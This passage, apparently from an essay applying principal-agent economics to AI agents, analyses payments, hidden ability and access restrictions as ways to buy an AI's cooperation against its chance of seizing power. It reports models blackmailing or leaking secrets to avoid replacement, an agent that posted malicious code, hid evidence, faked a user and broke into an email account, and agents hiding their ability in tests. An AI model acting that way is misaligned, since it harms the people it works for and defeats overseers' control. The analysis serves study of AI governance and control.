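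The payment an agent will accept also depends on timing. An agent whose chance is 1% today but will be 20% next year has little reason to accept 10 now, unless it expects its developer to replace it first. Deals therefore cost least with systems that are still weak and expect to stay weak.

If the agent's odds are also hidden, the principal has to pay an information rent on top of the outside option. If the principal cannot tell an agent with a 1% chance from one with a 20% chance, it has to offer 200 to be sure that both accept. The weaker agent then gets 190 more than it needed.

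Both sides also need a reason to keep the bargain. An agent that receives 200 in advance still has its 20% chance of seizing the rest, so the principal should pay only after the danger has passed. But by then the principal has less reason to pay. Armstrong's question about enforcement therefore applies to this deal too, and it now matters as much to the agent as to the principal.

### Whether incentives reach AI agents

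All these prices depend on an AI agent wanting something its principal can give or withhold. Kolt doubts this, because incentive pay works through self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Fines and prison would not deter a system that does not value money or freedom. Developers might be able to make AI agents value these things, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. He cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that a program designed to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. A system that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

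Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, since many AI failures come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. A bonus would not help a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case. That objection should weaken as systems become more competent. The objection about self-interest would remain, but it also counts against the fear of high rents, since an agent that wants nothing for itself does not need to be paid.

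In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Paulius Rauba and colleagues argue that AI agents already show conflicting aims. They cite tests by Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The paper treats such scheming as a familiar agency problem. A model exploits hidden knowledge when it pretends to share its developer's aims until the developer releases it, and takes hidden action when it secretly works against its principal after release.

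This classification helps match problems with remedies, since better screening addresses hidden knowledge and better monitoring addresses hidden action. But Rauba and colleagues admit it is unclear what a contract with an AI system would be, and suggest treating the system's public release as the moment of signing. They also argue for using incentives but leave open what the principal would offer as a reward. The models in Anthropic's tests acted as if they wanted to keep running, and a cash bonus would not give them that. A developer could promise not to replace a model, but would then lose the benefit of a better one.

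Guoqiang Tian's *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, revised in October 2026, models a principal who can control an agent's permissions as well as its pay. It distinguishes what the agent can do from what the principal permits it to do. The principal can restrict the agent's access to tools, computing power, communications and other systems, and can make later permissions depend on earlier conduct.

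Restricting access can directly lower the price of an agent's cooperation. Suppose an agent's work is worth 100 with an internet connection and 60 without one, and that removing the connection cuts its chance of a successful seizure from 20% to 1%. No deal is possible with the connection, but without it the principal can pay the agent 10 and keep 50. The lost 40 is a distortion that the principal accepts in order to weaken the agent's outside option rather than to reduce an information rent.

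Tian's framework also suggests when to relax such limits. In one version of the model, an agent's initial private knowledge becomes steadily less relevant to its later behaviour, so the restrictions that the principal uses to limit information rents loosen over time. Restrictions that deter hidden actions need not loosen, so the principal cannot safely grant more freedom just because time has passed. The approach also assumes that the controls work. It relies on computer security where ordinary contracts rely on courts, and a very capable agent might defeat both.

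Tian builds on work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in which agents can understate their ability but cannot always overstate it. If a principal pays the higher price only to agents that demonstrate the ability that justifies it, weak agents cannot collect it, and the rent of 190 disappears. However, an able agent may prefer to hide its ability in tests, and will reveal it only if the payment is worth more than the opportunities it would lose by doing so.

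### Shaping the agent's aims

A developer might avoid paying rents at all by giving the agent the right aims. In 2020, one reader of Carlier and Davidson's article suggested that the "contract" with an AI system is its motivation, which the system would try to preserve, so no court would have to enforce it. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh make a similar point in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Most people dislike work, but a developer could in principle design an AI agent's rewards so that it does not shirk, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary.

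If an agent wanted only what its principal wanted, rents would disappear however capable the agent became. It would report its costs truthfully, work carefully without a bonus and see no benefit in seizing anything. Giving an agent its principal's goals is the best answer to the fear that more capable agents must be more expensive, because it removes the conflict of interest that every rent requires.

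It assumes that training produces the aims the developer intended. Hadfield and Koh themselves doubt this, writing that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. The argument also assumes that the developer can tell whether training has worked, but an agent's true aims are hidden knowledge too, and an agent with the wrong aims may behave well until it has more freedom. Finally, it assumes that the developer corrects any mistakes before the agent can resist correction.

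Christiano has become much less confident that developers will manage this. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September that he had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and people would make it safe. He now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that current training rewards a model for getting a high score, not for helping people.

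Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, Field reports, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent was pursuing its assigned task by means its principal had not ruled out, and it did not misbehave because it had been offered too little money.

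One incident cannot show how often this happens, and Christiano's forecast does not come from agency theory. If he is right, the main problem in governing AI agents would be the risk of takeover rather than the size of their rents. Hinton compared the problem to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult". Hanson's young monarch had an easier job, because the child could choose among ministers and Hanson assumed that the chosen minister would not seize power.

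Shaping an agent's aims can reduce what the principal has to pay, even if the shaping sometimes fails. Suppose training gives nine agents in ten the intended aims, while the tenth has a 20% chance of seizing something it values at 1,000. The principal cannot tell them apart, so it offers just over 200 to any agent that admits to having other aims and gives up its access. Every agent would claim the money in an ordinary screening problem, but the nine with the intended aims would not, because they do not want to cost their principal anything. If each of the nine does work worth 100, the principal keeps an average of about 70 per agent, after spending an average of about 20 per agent on the offer. The tenth agent will accept only if it believes the principal will still pay after the agent can no longer take anything.
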